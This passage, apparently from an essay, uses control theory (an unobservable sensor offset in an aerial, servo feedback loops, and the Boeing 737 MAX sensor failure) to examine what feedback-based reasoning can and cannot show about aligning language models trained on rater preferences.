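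The aerial shows what a result about observability can offer. The engineer sees only the sum of the true error, *e*, and the detector's offset, *b*:

*s* = *e* + *b*.

While the ordered angle stays fixed, the motor turns the aerial at a speed of *Ks*, so the signal changes at the rate −*Ks*. Because this rate depends only on the sum, *s*, the signal fades to zero in the same way whether the aerial ends up right or 1 degree wrong. The engineer can't separate *e* from *b* by watching the signal for longer. Control theorists call such an offset unobservable.

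By the same reasoning, if all of a developer's data is preferences from raters who share a bias, collecting more of it won't reveal the bias. Control theory can show the developer that it needs another kind of measurement before it pays for another 30,000 rankings, but it can't supply the right answer about the letter to the brother. Stability helps even less, because the aerial with the false zero is stable at the wrong angle.

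A theorem of this kind also needs equations for the system. The aerial has one short equation, while a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and does not respond in simple proportion to its inputs. Researchers can analyse a simplified model instead, but their proofs hold only for that simplified model. Beth would answer that a proof about flight in a vacuum is still useful if engineers can use it to work out where to put the steering jets, which is a fair reply as long as somebody then tests the real rocket.

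The comparison with a feedback loop has limits as well. According to *When control meets large language models*, recent surveys of training on human preferences treat the feedback as a closed-loop signal at the core of alignment. This describes training better than use, though even in training, a reward model stood in for the people during InstructGPT's last step. A servo constantly compares its output with its input, so it can follow an input that changes. A released model stays the same until the developer trains a new version, so it doesn't adjust to each complaint or to changes in what people want.

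Tallam approaches the subject through systems engineering, using case studies such as the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. Tallam calls this a failure of alignment and criticises the lack of a second source of data, the poor means of overriding the software, and the pilots' training. These are sound engineering criticisms, and the first applies to any chatbot whose developer relies on a single reward model.

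Tallam also criticises the software for not learning from experience. This is less convincing, since a program that learned from a false reading would have learned the wrong lesson. A second sensor could have exposed the fault because both sensors measure the same angle, and the pilots, passengers and airline all wanted the aircraft to stay in the air. But if a second group of chatbot raters disagreed with the first, they might have found a mistake, or they might just want something different from the chatbot.
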